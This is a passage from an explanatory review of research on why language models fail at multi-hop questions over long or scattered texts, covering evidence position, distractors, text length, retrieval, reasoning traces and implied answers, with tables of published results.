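| Question type | Evidence | Effect of steps or thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Sprague and colleagues: prompted steps, 14 models | +27.6 |
| Multi-hop, short text | Sprague and colleagues: MuSiQue, prompted steps, 14 models | −1.2 |
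| Several long documents | Zhu and colleagues: prompted steps, 7 models, 90 questions | +5.4 |
| One long document | Zhu and colleagues: prompted steps, 7 models | +2.1 |
| One long document, as page images | *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA*: thinking on or off, 6 set-ups | +4 to +6 in five, no clear gain in one |
| Multi-hop, from memory | You and colleagues: thinking on or off, 4 models | +13.0 for three hops, +16.9 for six |
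| Bridge questions on a long, changing text | Kim and colleagues: thinking on or off, 3 models | +12 to +21 |
| One hop among 80 documents | Wang, Li and Zeng: distilled against base models, 4 pairs | +2 to +13 |
| Multi-hop, by a model trained to search | *Learning to Program Retrievals*: thinking on or off, 2 models | −1 to −2 |
| Counting and finding records by position | *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*: thinking on or off, 2 models | +31 to +85 |
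| One planted fact in a long text | Zhu and colleagues: prompted steps, 7 models | None, or a loss |
| Trivial counting with distractors | Gema and colleagues: long against short reasoning, Claude Opus 4 | About −10 to −20 |

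## Why do models fail when the evidence is scattered through a long text?

Step-by-step reasoning tends to help more as texts get longer, so long texts probably cause some difficulty that reasoning can partly overcome. Suppose passages A and B, which together answer the Orlin question, are among 20 documents. There are four likely causes of failure. The model may overlook one of the passages because of its position, for example in the middle of the prompt. A and B may be harder to connect because they are far apart. Distractors such as C and D may mislead the model. Finally, the length of the text may make the model worse at the task, even if the extra text is blank.

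In ordinary use, all four causes change at once. Adding ten documents makes the text longer, brings in more distractors, and usually moves A and B further apart. To isolate one cause, an experiment has to change it and hold the others fixed. Some of the experiments below do this only partly.

The kind of error also matters. A model may overlook a needed passage (a recognition failure) or find the needed passages but combine them wrongly (a synthesis failure).

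### Position and distance among 20 documents

Earlier work on questions that need only one passage had found that models use information best when it is at the start or end of a prompt, an effect called "lost in the middle". In *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024) tested whether the distance between passages also matters when a question needs two or more. They gave models 20 documents per question and varied the positions of the gold documents, which contain the needed evidence, placing them either next to each other or with distractors in between. They counted a reply as correct if it contained the reference answer.

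Baker and colleagues concluded that distance matters because average accuracy was higher when the gold documents were adjacent. But this average mixes distance with position, because two of the five adjacent placements for two-hop questions put both gold documents at one end of the prompt, and none of the separated placements did. The table uses their full results to make a fairer comparison, showing accuracy on two-hop questions without chain-of-thought prompting.

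| Model | Dataset | Adjacent, at an end | Adjacent, in the middle | Separated, in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | HotpotQA | 75.3% | 71.8% | 70.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | MuSiQue | 54.5% | 42.9% | 39.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 64.4% | 59.1% | 57.1% |
| MPT-7B | HotpotQA | 52.6% | 47.0% | 40.0% |
| MPT-7B | MuSiQue | 33.4% | 22.0% | 21.6% |
| MPT-7B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.7% | 27.5% | 27.1% |

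The first column gives the average score for positions 1–2 and 19–20, and the second gives the average for positions 5–6, 10–11 and 15–16. In the last column, the gold documents were either at positions 5 and 10 or at positions 10 and 15.

Moving an adjacent pair from an end to the middle lowered scores by 3.5 to 11.6 points. Separating a pair that was already in the middle lowered them by at most 3.3 points in five of the six rows, and by 7 points in the other. Distance seems to matter, but usually less than position.

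The position effect was largest on MuSiQue, where the models could answer the fewest questions from memory. A passage's position matters little if the model can recall the answer without it. With no documents, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 40.6% of the HotpotQA questions but only 14.4% of the MuSiQue questions.

Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by similar amounts wherever the evidence was. Averaged over the six rows, the gain was 5.4 points for pairs at an end, 6.2 for adjacent pairs in the middle and 6.8 for separated pairs. The gap between the best and worst columns shrank only from 9.6 to 8.2 points. The written steps may not account for all of these gains, because the chain-of-thought prompts, unlike the ordinary ones, included solved examples. On four-hop MuSiQue questions, the same prompting lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy in eight of the nine placements.

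These models date from 2023, and training can change the position effect a lot. *LongCrafter* (2026) compared models with the same base but different long-text training data. With LongCrafter's data, accuracy at finding evidence stayed nearly perfect at every position. With two other datasets, accuracy fell as the evidence moved later, to about 71% for a Llama model and 40% for a Qwen model.

### Eighteen documents in three blocks

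Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, reached a different conclusion about distance. They tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on questions from MuSiQue and from NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events. Each prompt contained 18 documents, two of which held the evidence needed to answer the question. They divided the documents into beginning, middle and final blocks of six.

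In one experiment, both gold documents were in the same block, with the first at the start and the second one to five places away. Accuracy typically varied by no more than about 3 points as that distance changed. Moving both documents to another block had a much larger effect. On MuSiQue, Ministral 8B's accuracy fell by 14.7 points when the evidence moved from the first block to the last.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues put the gold documents in different blocks. They report that accuracy fell to about the level of the weaker block, rather than to a point halfway between the two. They call this the "Weakest Link Law", meaning that the passage the model is least likely to find limits its accuracy.

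The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions. Both put at most four documents between the gold pair when they kept the pair in roughly the same region of the prompt. In the earlier study, separating the pair mostly led to losses of 3 points or less, a range that Zhang and colleagues treat as negligible. Neither study tested large distances. MuSiQue documents average about 85 words, so 18 of them make a text of only about 1,500 words.

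The studies do differ on the end of the prompt, where models used evidence well in the first study but poorly for MuSiQue questions in the second. The position of the question may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues put the question before the documents for MuSiQue, so the last block was furthest from it. For NeoQA they put it after the documents, and the position of the evidence had a smaller effect, with a different pattern. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show whether the question's position was the cause.

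*DocScope* (2026) tested larger distances, using whole documents, and found that questions were harder when the pages with the evidence were far apart. The average position of those pages mattered less. This is a correlation across different questions, however, and pages that are far apart may also differ more in content. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) measured both page distance and difference in content for 186 questions whose evidence lay on separate pages of one document, and difference in content predicted errors better. Accuracy was also higher when the evidence came from two documents (75.7%) than from one (61.2%), which would be surprising if physical separation were the main problem.

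### Telling the model where to look

To find out why some positions were worse, Zhang and colleagues added an instruction that named the two gold documents (say, Document 3 and Document 15) and told the model that they contained the answer and should be its main reference. This should help if the model had been overlooking a passage, but should make little difference if it had found both passages and could not combine them.

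On MuSiQue, the instruction raised accuracy in the last block by 4.8 to 11.5 points, depending on the model, and closed much of the gap with the first block. Naming one gold document and one wrong one also helped. One model attended more to the gold documents in cases where the instruction had corrected its answer. These results suggest that models lose accuracy in poor positions mainly because they fail to recognize the relevant evidence.

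The instruction may also help in other ways. It tells the model to give less weight to 16 distractors, which also makes the evidence easier to combine. Telling the model that the answer is in two particular documents also discourages it from declaring the question unanswerable, which the MuSiQue prompt allowed.

Recognition failures also explain only the difference between positions. The models made many errors even when the prompt contained nothing but the two gold documents:

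| Model | MuSiQue, exact match | NeoQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.45% | 66.42% |
| Ministral 8B | 37.40% | 63.18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.58% | 68.91% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 41.57% | 69.15% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking off | 42.46% | 71.64% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking on | 44.70% | 71.64% |

The MuSiQue scores overstate the number of real errors because they use exact match. But on NeoQA, which is multiple choice, the models still got 28% to 37% of questions wrong when given only the relevant documents, so these errors can't come from overlooking a passage among distractors.

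The same table helps to separate the effect of distractors from the effect of position. Adding the 16 distractors lowered Ministral 8B's accuracy on MuSiQue by 7.7 points when the gold documents were in the first block. Moving the gold documents to the middle block lowered it by another 11 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 40.45% with the gold documents alone to an average of 23.3% with all 18 documents. The distractors also made the text longer, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of their content.

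Qwen3 8B in thinking mode largely avoided these losses. With all 18 documents in the prompt, it matched or exceeded its score with only the gold documents, though it used about five times as many tokens as in non-thinking mode. According to an appendix, though, every model, including this one, lost some accuracy to distractors on MuSiQue. Thinking also protected the model when the instruction named two wrong documents. Its accuracy stayed high, while the other models did worse on MuSiQue and their replies roughly doubled in length.

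When the model was given only the gold documents, however, thinking added just 2.2 points on MuSiQue and nothing on NeoQA. Reasoning seems to have helped this model mainly to find the evidence and ignore the rest, and hardly at all to combine it.

### Does the weakest link set the limit?

The weakest-link claim competes with a simpler idea. If a model needs both passages and finds each one independently, its chance of finding both is the product of the two probabilities. Suppose it notices a passage in a good block with probability 0.9 and one in a poor block with probability 0.5. The two rules predict:

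| Placement | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the good block | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| One in each block | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Both in the poor block | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When the passages are in different blocks, the two rules' predictions are too close to tell apart. If the model answers correctly 40% of the time once it has found both passages, accuracy would be 20% under one rule and 18% under the other. That difference is smaller than the variation Zhang and colleagues treat as negligible.

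The last row is more useful because the two rules give different results there. Moving the second passage into the poor block as well changes nothing under the minimum rule, but it nearly halves the chance of success under the product rule. Zhang and colleagues report no change, which is evidence that the failures are not independent.

It isn't evidence for a special law, however, because a model that attends little to the last block may either find both passages there or miss both. The chance of finding both would then be close to 0.5 in the last row and about 0.45 in the row above, which fits the results about as well as the minimum does. Longer chains would be a stronger test. If a model finds each of four passages 90% of the time, the minimum is 0.90 but the product is 0.66. The study used only two gold documents per question, and no model had more than 14 billion parameters.

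### The order of the documents

When most language models process a passage, they can use earlier text but not later text. If passage B comes before passage A, the model processes "Marta Voss was born in Telmark" before the statement that Voss designed the Orlin Bridge. It can still connect the two facts later, but the order A, B follows the chain and might be easier.

*Masking in Multi-hop QA* (Huang, Vougiouklis et al., 2025) tested whether document order affects accuracy on 2,417 MuSiQue questions, each with up to 20 documents. The documents needed for the answer were placed in the order of the hops or in reverse, and both arrangements were compared with the original order. For eight Qwen and Llama models without further training, reordering changed accuracy by at most about 2 points, with no consistent direction. After training on MuSiQue, all eight did better than with the original order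 when the documents were in hop order (by 1.0 to 3.7 points) and worse when they were in reverse (by 1.4 to 4.3 points).

The researchers also let the trained models read the documents in both directions, so that they could use A when reading B, wherever A appeared. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 7.8 points, and the order of the documents generally mattered less.

Huang and colleagues also varied the distance between gold documents. They kept the last gold document at the end of the prompt and inserted up to five distractors between one gold document and the next. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B generally fell as the number of distractors rose, unless the model had been trained on MuSiQue. But every distractor also pushed the earlier gold documents towards the middle of the prompt, so this experiment can't separate the effect of distance from that of position either.

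Even when hop order makes little difference on average, the arrangement of the documents can matter a lot for a particular question. Huang and colleagues shuffled the documents 20 times per question and ranked the shuffles by the most attention any one document received. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy was almost twice as high on the top-ranked shuffles as on the bottom-ranked ones. Using the top-ranked shuffle for each question raised the model's accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%. In these shuffles, the document for the last hop tended to be near the end.

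In another test, the researchers removed the first gold document from two-hop questions whose first hop Qwen2.5 7B could not answer from memory. The model's accuracy fell from 26.0% to 20.8% when it answered directly, and from 40.3% to 14.8% with chain-of-thought prompting. Evidently, most of the correct direct answers did not need the first document but the additional correct answers from chain-of-thought prompting did, so written steps made the model use more of the evidence on these questions.

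### Length without distraction

In all these experiments, the text around the evidence contained other information. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length by removing that information. They split short problems into evidence and a question, then put filler between the two. The tasks were school mathematics, exam questions, programming, and adding three of 50 listed numbers.

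The first experiments used essays as filler and separately tested whether the model could recite the evidence and the question word for word and whether it could solve the problem. Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly in a text of 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy on them was 24.2 points lower than with the short text. On the addition task, about 7,000 tokens cut its accuracy by 59 points but its recitation score by only 8.

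The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. The losses generally shrank but did not disappear. With 30,000 spaces, Llama lost 48 points on the addition task and Mistral 7B lost 30 on school mathematics. In one example, a model correctly wrote that x1 is 100 and that x2 equals x1, so x2 is 100. It then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not solve the problem. This is a synthesis failure because the model had already written down the fact it needed.

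The researchers then blocked all attention to the filler. The model could use only the evidence and the question, as in the short version, but their positions were numbered as if 30,000 tokens lay between them.

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, blocked filler | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, blocked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
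| Exam questions (MMLU) | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

The models could not read the filler, so it could not have distracted them. The distance between the evidence and the question could still explain the drop, so in another test the blank spaces came first and the evidence stood directly before the question. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. Length itself therefore seems to hurt performance in these two models.

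Stronger models lost much less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, 3.1 on programming and 1 on exam questions, and nothing on addition. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school mathematics and lost less than 4 on any other task. The paper also tests a Claude model, but reports the same four figures for addition and programming. At least one of those rows is probably a mistake, so the Claude results are best left aside.

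The experiments have two limits. All the evidence was in one block, so they test how length affects solving a problem, not how well models link scattered passages. The models also recited the evidence and solved the problem in separate runs, so perfect recitation does not prove that they identified the right evidence while solving. Having the models recite the evidence and then answer from the recitation alone recovered much of the loss, but this would help whether they had missed the evidence or length had impaired their reasoning.

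A later study, *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026), varied both text length and the position of the evidence. It compared performance on full texts with performance when models received only the needed evidence. In three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, full-text performance relative to this baseline fell as texts grew longer and rose as the evidence moved towards the end. Each effect was clear in an analysis that included both.

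### Is the bottleneck in searching or in reading?

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) uses "retrieval" to mean searching a collection for the text to give the model. Du and colleagues use it to mean finding facts in a text that the model has already received. This difference explains why the paper's title seems to contradict Du and colleagues' finding that models fail despite perfect retrieval.

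Their search program divided 609 news articles into 6,296 chunks of 256 tokens. It converted each chunk and each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returned the chunks most similar to the question. Each question needed two to four facts from different articles. Across 2,255 questions, the ten top-ranked chunks contained at least one needed fact 82% of the time, but all the needed facts only 19% of the time. On questions that require inferring a bridge entity, they contained all the needed facts 8% of the time. Such questions often depend on a passage like B, which the question's wording does not point to.

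The researchers then compared two ways of supplying text for a sample of 50 questions. In one, the model received every article that contained facts it needed plus 20 others, about 58,000 tokens in total. In the other, it received the best chunks from the whole collection. In both cases it had to cite the lines it used.

| | Gold articles and 20 others | Best 10 chunks | Best 200 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
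| Questions with every needed fact in the text | 100% | 28% | 90% |
| GPT-5, correct answers | 86% | 60% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, correct answers | 82% | 48% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, correct answers | 78% | 44% | 66% |

Incomplete evidence is a serious problem for the ten-chunk version. But the comparison is unequal, as Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge, because the first condition always includes the evidence, while the others require searching all 609 articles for it. The gap therefore measures how much performance drops when this particular program has to search a large collection, and a better search method might narrow it.

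The table again shows that a model can answer correctly without all the evidence. With ten chunks, GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly, although the chunks contained every needed fact for only 28% of the questions. It therefore answered at least 32% of all questions correctly without the full evidence, whether through memory, shortcuts or guessing.

A fairer comparison used questions about scientific papers and gave each model either all 11 papers or only the three most relevant paragraphs from them. On the 38 answerable questions, all five models scored higher with the full papers, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only three paragraphs, the models more often labelled an answerable question unanswerable. Three paragraphs is a tight limit, though, and allowing more might have reduced these errors.

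*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization* supports the same conclusion about search. When a program first has to find the passages, the multi-hop failures are consistent with incomplete evidence. The paper's controlled tests still show losses from text length and the position of the evidence. The same system can therefore miss a passage the model needs to link the evidence and also overlook passages the model has been given.

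Banerjee and colleagues also tested how well recent models read scattered facts. They placed two related facts at random among thousands of unrelated one-sentence facts, in texts of up to a million characters. One fact might name the product a company launched, and the other the city where the company is based. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of the questions correctly at every length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 93% and 100% on texts of up to 700,000 characters. For these models, length and distance alone are no longer much of an obstacle when the surrounding text is clearly irrelevant.

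Reading real news was harder, at least when the models had to cite their evidence. Given all the needed articles, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash each answered correctly and cited every needed line on only 28% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 8%. A missing citation does not prove that the model ignored the passage, but the claim that reading is not the bottleneck holds better for the models' answers than for the evidence they cite.

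### Shorter traces in longer texts

In *Reasoning on Multiple Needles In A Haystack*, Wang (2025) found that two models wrote shorter reasoning traces as the text grew longer, although a longer text should call for a longer trace if reasoning helps a model find scattered evidence. The study scattered two gold passages and eight distractors through essays of increasing length. To exclude answers from memory, Wang kept only the questions that a model answered correctly with the gold passages and wrongly without them. Accuracy hardly fell with text length before this filtering but fell clearly for all six models afterwards, so recalled answers had been hiding the decline.

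To look for the cause, Wang moved the two gold passages around in texts of 10,000 tokens. Accuracy showed no clear trend when the passages moved through the text together, or when the distance between them varied from 1,000 to 9,000 tokens, a much wider range than in the 18-document study. These results are further evidence that distance matters little, but the tests seem to have used only the 129 questions that remained for every model. At 70% accuracy, the standard error for 129 questions is 4 points, so the tests could easily miss a small effect.

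Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a long-text version of Llama 3 8B both wrote shorter traces and became less accurate as the input grew. Wang suggests that the shorter traces caused the errors because they left out necessary information. But a model that overlooks passage B also has less to write about, so overlooking the evidence could have shortened the trace.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence that the content of the trace matters. Wang trained the Llama model on traces that list the relevant information, give an answer, check for omissions and then answer again. Before training, the model's accuracy fell by 25.8 points, from 85.7% with 1,000 tokens of text to 59.9% with 10,000. After training, it fell by only 4.6 points. When the model was trained on the same questions with answers alone, it still fell by 23.9 points. The new traces were both longer and better organised, so the experiment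 does not show which difference mattered.

### Scattered decoys and newer models

Strong models may no longer have much difficulty with unrelated filler, but they can still fail when text almost fits the question. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models a list of about 26,000 random strings (128,000 tokens) and asked them to find five neighbouring strings in alphabetical order. A harder version added eight decoys, each with two strings in the wrong order, either scattered through the list or grouped together with the correct sequence. They also ran the task on word lists from real documents, with target sequences of six to ten words.

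| Version | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings, no decoys | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Random strings, scattered decoys | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Random strings, grouped decoys | 98% | 70% | 64% |
| Real words, no decoys | 61% | 36% | 6% |
| Real words, scattered decoys | 49% | 36% | 11% |
| Real words, grouped decoys | 93% | 68% | 56% |

All three models used high reasoning effort. The second and third rows have the same number of decoys and the same list length, and differ only in arrangement. Scattering eight near misses was enough to make the models fail almost completely.

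However, models usually did better with grouped decoys than with no decoys at all, probably because several nearly sorted sequences in one place mark the region to search. The grouped decoys are therefore not a neutral control. Scattered decoys also hurt performance much less when the task used real words. Each candidate is complete in one place, so the task does not require linking passages. It is closer to the first step of a multi-hop question, finding the right passage among similar ones. Current models also differed widely at this step on REALHOP's long documents.

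A text can become much harder to search when it contains more candidates, even if the number of tokens stays the same. Jain and Velingker used shorter strings to fit 60,000 of them into the same 128,000 tokens, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10% with the highest output limit.

Even without decoys, turning reasoning off cut Opus 4.6's score on random strings from 97% to 25%, and GPT-5.4's from 62% to 2%. With reasoning on, the main cause of failure was running out of the 16,000 output tokens allowed, which had to cover the reasoning as well. Raising the limit to 128,000 increased GPT-5.4's score without decoys from 62% to 92%. None of the wrong answers began with the right string, so the models had failed to find the sequence, not just to copy it.

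Raising the token limit did not always help. When Jain and Velingker gave Opus 4.6 a limit of 64,000 tokens on five problems where it had run out, it ran out again on some and wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens on others before declining to answer. The open models' traces show how this can happen. In some, the model reached the correct place in the list, became uncertain and repeated the same line over and over, while in others it copied long stretches of the list word for word.

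## What happens when no passage states the answer?

In the original Orlin question, the answer "Telmark" appears in passage B. Suppose B instead reads "Marta Voss turned 34 on the day the Orlin Bridge opened in 1931", and the question is what year the bridge's designer was born. No passage contains the year, but it follows from the text: 1931 − 34 = 1897. Without B, passage A still names Voss as the designer, but the remaining text has nothing about her age or birthplace, so the right reply is that the information is missing.

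A small change in wording can determine whether the text implies an answer. If B read only "Marta Voss was 34 when the Orlin Bridge opened in 1931", her birth year could be 1896 or 1897, depending on her birthday, and a model that answered "1897" would be guessing. Models can therefore fail either by missing an answer that the text implies or by giving one that it doesn't.

### A sentence that shares no words with the question

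Even an easy inference fails if the model doesn't notice the sentence it depends on. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tests this by hiding one sentence in a long text. One such sentence is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" The opera house is in Dresden, so the answer is Yuki. Asking who has been to the state of Saxony is harder, because the model must also know that Dresden is in Saxony. The paper calls these links hops, but no passage states them, so the model has to supply them from memory. Other questions depend on common sense, such as knowing that a vegan can't eat a fish-based meal.

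Most tests of whether a model can find evidence in a text let it do so by matching words from the question. Modarressi and colleagues measured what share of a question's words also occur in the text that answers it. The share was 91% in the standard hidden-sentence test and 69% to 81% in two sets of questions about several documents, but only 7% in their NoLiMa test.

The researchers built the background texts by joining random snippets from ten books. They removed sentences containing words too similar to those in the questions, along with anything that might suggest a different answer. They tested 58 pairs of question and hidden sentence in five background texts, placing the hidden sentence at 26 positions in each, for a total of 7,540 tests at each length. The table shows four of the 13 models in the main results, with lengths in tokens.

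| Model | Short text | 8,000 | 32,000 | 32,000, one link | 32,000, two links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 89.2% | 69.7% | 79.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 72.1% | 42.7% | 56.2% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6% | 63.9% | 48.2% | 55.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 61.7% | 29.8% | 45.2% | 10.9% |

At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models scored less than half of their short-text score. This comparison slightly exaggerates the decline, because the short-text score uses each question's best result from three lengths. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts with either one link or two, so the second link made questions harder only in long texts.

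Another experiment confirms that the models mostly failed to find the sentence. The researchers kept the same question but added four names to choose from, including the right one. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 56.2% to 93.1% with one link and from 25.9% to 87.2% with two. Four options make guessing easier, but guessing alone would yield only 25%. The model still had to know that the opera house is in Dresden, but it could now search for "Yuki", a word that occurs in the text.

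Matching words can also mislead a model. In a further test, if a question mentioned Dresden, for example, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence about a newspaper article on Dresden. This reduced the longest text on which GPT-4o kept at least 85% of its short-text score from 8,000 tokens to 1,000.

Word order within the hidden sentence mattered too. Models did worse when the landmark came before the name, as in "The Semper Opera House is next to where Yuki lives". The model processes the opera house before it reaches Yuki's name, so its internal record of the opera house can't include Yuki.

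### Why written steps help less here

Modarressi and colleagues compared direct answers with chain-of-thought prompting for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Questions | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link, direct | 90.3% | 84.1% | 73.2% | 56.2% |
| One link, steps | 95.6% | 91.1% | 82.6% | 60.6% |
| Two links, direct | 70.7% | 57.4% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| Two links, steps | 82.4% | 70.1% | 56.7% | 34.3% |

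Writing out steps helped at every length, and by more points when there were two links. But the model always scored lower on two-link questions with steps than on one-link questions without them. The gains were smallest at 32,000 tokens, where scores were lowest. Some of the improvement may come from the instructions, because only the chain-of-thought prompt included a warning that the model might have to infer the answer.

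Reasoning models did better, though not well enough to solve the problem. The researchers tested them on the ten pairs that had been hardest for the ordinary models:

| Model | Short text | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct | 98.3% | 37.2% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, steps | 97.1% | 51.2% | 10.1% |
| Llama 70B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 99.9% | 75.5% | 20.7% |
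| o3-mini | 98.8% | 36.9% | 18.9% |
| o1 | 99.9% | 78.0% | 31.1% |

The selection of hard pairs is somewhat unfair to the ordinary Llama model because it depended partly on that model's mistakes. Even so, the distilled model lost most of its advantage in points between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens.

On the Orlin question, writing "Marta Voss" gives a model a new name to search for. The Dresden question has no such intermediate step. Modarressi and colleagues point out that it contains a single clue and can't be broken into simpler questions.

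A model could still try to find the right sentence by reasoning. It could list things found in Dresden and look for each of them in the text, but the list might include dozens of buildings and paintings before it reached the opera house. Or it could check every sentence for a connection with Dresden, but a text of 32,000 tokens has more than a thousand sentences. The hard part is finding the right sentence, and a reasoning trace can spell out the connection only after the model has done that.

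Both strategies need a long trace, but the chain-of-thought prompt limited the model to three sentences, and the reasoning models could write at most 1,536 tokens, including the answer. Current models often write far more, so these results probably understate what reasoning can do.

### Newer models on the same kind of question

An appendix to the paper adds results for models from 2025. GPT-4.1 scored 79.8% at 32,000 tokens and 64.7% at 128,000, compared with 69.7% and 56.0% for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning turned off, fell from 94.4% on short texts to 48.4% at 32,000 tokens.

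In 2026, Banerjee and colleagues adapted only the diet questions from NoLiMa for newer models. With one link, the question is who cannot eat fish-based meals. With two, it is who cannot eat brandade, so the model also has to know that brandade contains fish. The texts range from 10,000 to a million characters, or roughly 2,500 to 250,000 tokens. Each length has only 16 cases, so the table averages the paper's results over the shorter texts and over the longer ones. The models answered without explanation.

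| Model | One link, up to 100,000 characters | One link, 200,000 or more | Two links, up to 100,000 | Two links, 200,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.1% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (up to 700,000) | 96.9% | 77.1% | 92.7% | 50.0% |

GPT-5 rarely failed, even on texts of about 250,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still showed the original pattern. Its performance fell steeply in longer texts, and more steeply with two links. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, made about as many two-link errors in short texts as in long ones, so length does not explain those errors. It may have failed to connect brandade with fish, or made the connection but not named anyone on that basis.

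These scores are not comparable with the original ones. GPT-4.1 did much better on these questions than on the full NoLiMa at similar lengths, so they are probably easier than the rest. The diet questions also cover only two dietary restrictions, and stronger models have come out since.

Banerjee and colleagues also asked the models to cite the lines they had used. In the prompt's example reply, the line numbers come before the answer, so a model that follows it has to choose a sentence before answering. This very short written step targets the part of the task that NoLiMa makes hard. Across all lengths, citing lines raised two-link accuracy from 74% to 88% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 71% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but lowered it from 98% to 93% for GPT-5. GPT-4o lost 25 to 44 points on the longer texts.

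The citation prompt also told models to use only the context and to reply "NA" if the context did not contain the answer. Read literally, this instruction makes "NA" a defensible reply to the brandade question, because brandade's ingredients are not in the text. The losses may therefore be partly due to models following the instruction.

### Answers that have to be computed

Some answers require counting or arithmetic as well as search. SciTrek, a set of questions about collections of full-length scientific articles, includes "What is the smallest number of authors for any article in the collection?" A model has to count each article's authors and compare the counts.

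Li, Saparina and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning*, gave models the same SciTrek questions with two kinds of text. One was the full articles, about 83,000 tokens on average. The other was a summary of about 660 tokens with each article's title, authors and references. The scores are exact match:

| Model | Summary | Full articles |
|---|---|---|
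| Qwen3-235B, ordinary version | 72.7% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 85.6% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.2% | 30.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.2% | 3.0% |

The thinking version scored 12.9 points higher than the ordinary one on the summaries but only 3.6 points higher on the full articles. With 840 questions, the 3.6-point difference could be due to chance. Thinking apparently helped the model work out the answer once it had the right facts, but did little to help it collect them from a long text. The comparison doesn't strictly test thinking against direct answering, because the two versions were trained differently and the ordinary one may also write out steps.

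The summaries contain ready-made counts, such as "There are 2 authors", while a model given the full articles has to find the list of authors and count them itself. The reasoning required is therefore not quite the same for both texts, although Li and colleagues argue that it is. Part of the loss comes from counting, but the figures don't show how much.

Thinking helped models much more when they had to find evidence among 18 short documents or count records in a list than it did on SciTrek. But the SciTrek texts are far longer than those 18 documents, and the facts to count appear within ordinary pages rather than in a list.

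### Connections that the author never spelled out

*WILDTRACE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses evidence that is part of the original text, whereas NoLiMa's hidden sentences are artificial and SciTrek's questions come from databases. The sources in *WILDTRACE* are 214 technical incident reports and lesser-known works of English and Chinese literature, most of them longer than 128,000 tokens.

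One question about a work of about 950,000 tokens requires comparing two episodes in which missing communication makes an innocent person look guilty. In the first, about 9% of the way through, an aunt burns letters, so a young man seems to have defied an order he never received. In the second, more than 80% of the way through, a woman can't prove that she is married until her husband returns with the certificate. Readers have to infer that the causes differ: the aunt deliberately suppressed the letters, while the second misunderstanding came from a lack of proof and contact.

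Gemini 3.1 Pro explained this contrast almost perfectly. GPT-5.1 included parts of the first episode but missed much of the second, which looks like a recognition failure. Qwen3.7-Plus identified the shared theme but merged the two causes into one general misunderstanding, which is a synthesis failure.

Chen and colleagues looked for connected evidence in each source before writing a question about it. They discarded the 38% of candidate questions that a model could answer without the document, as well as those that needed only one clue. They also required that strong models could answer each question from the relevant excerpts alone. Of the 3,506 candidates, 481 met all the criteria.

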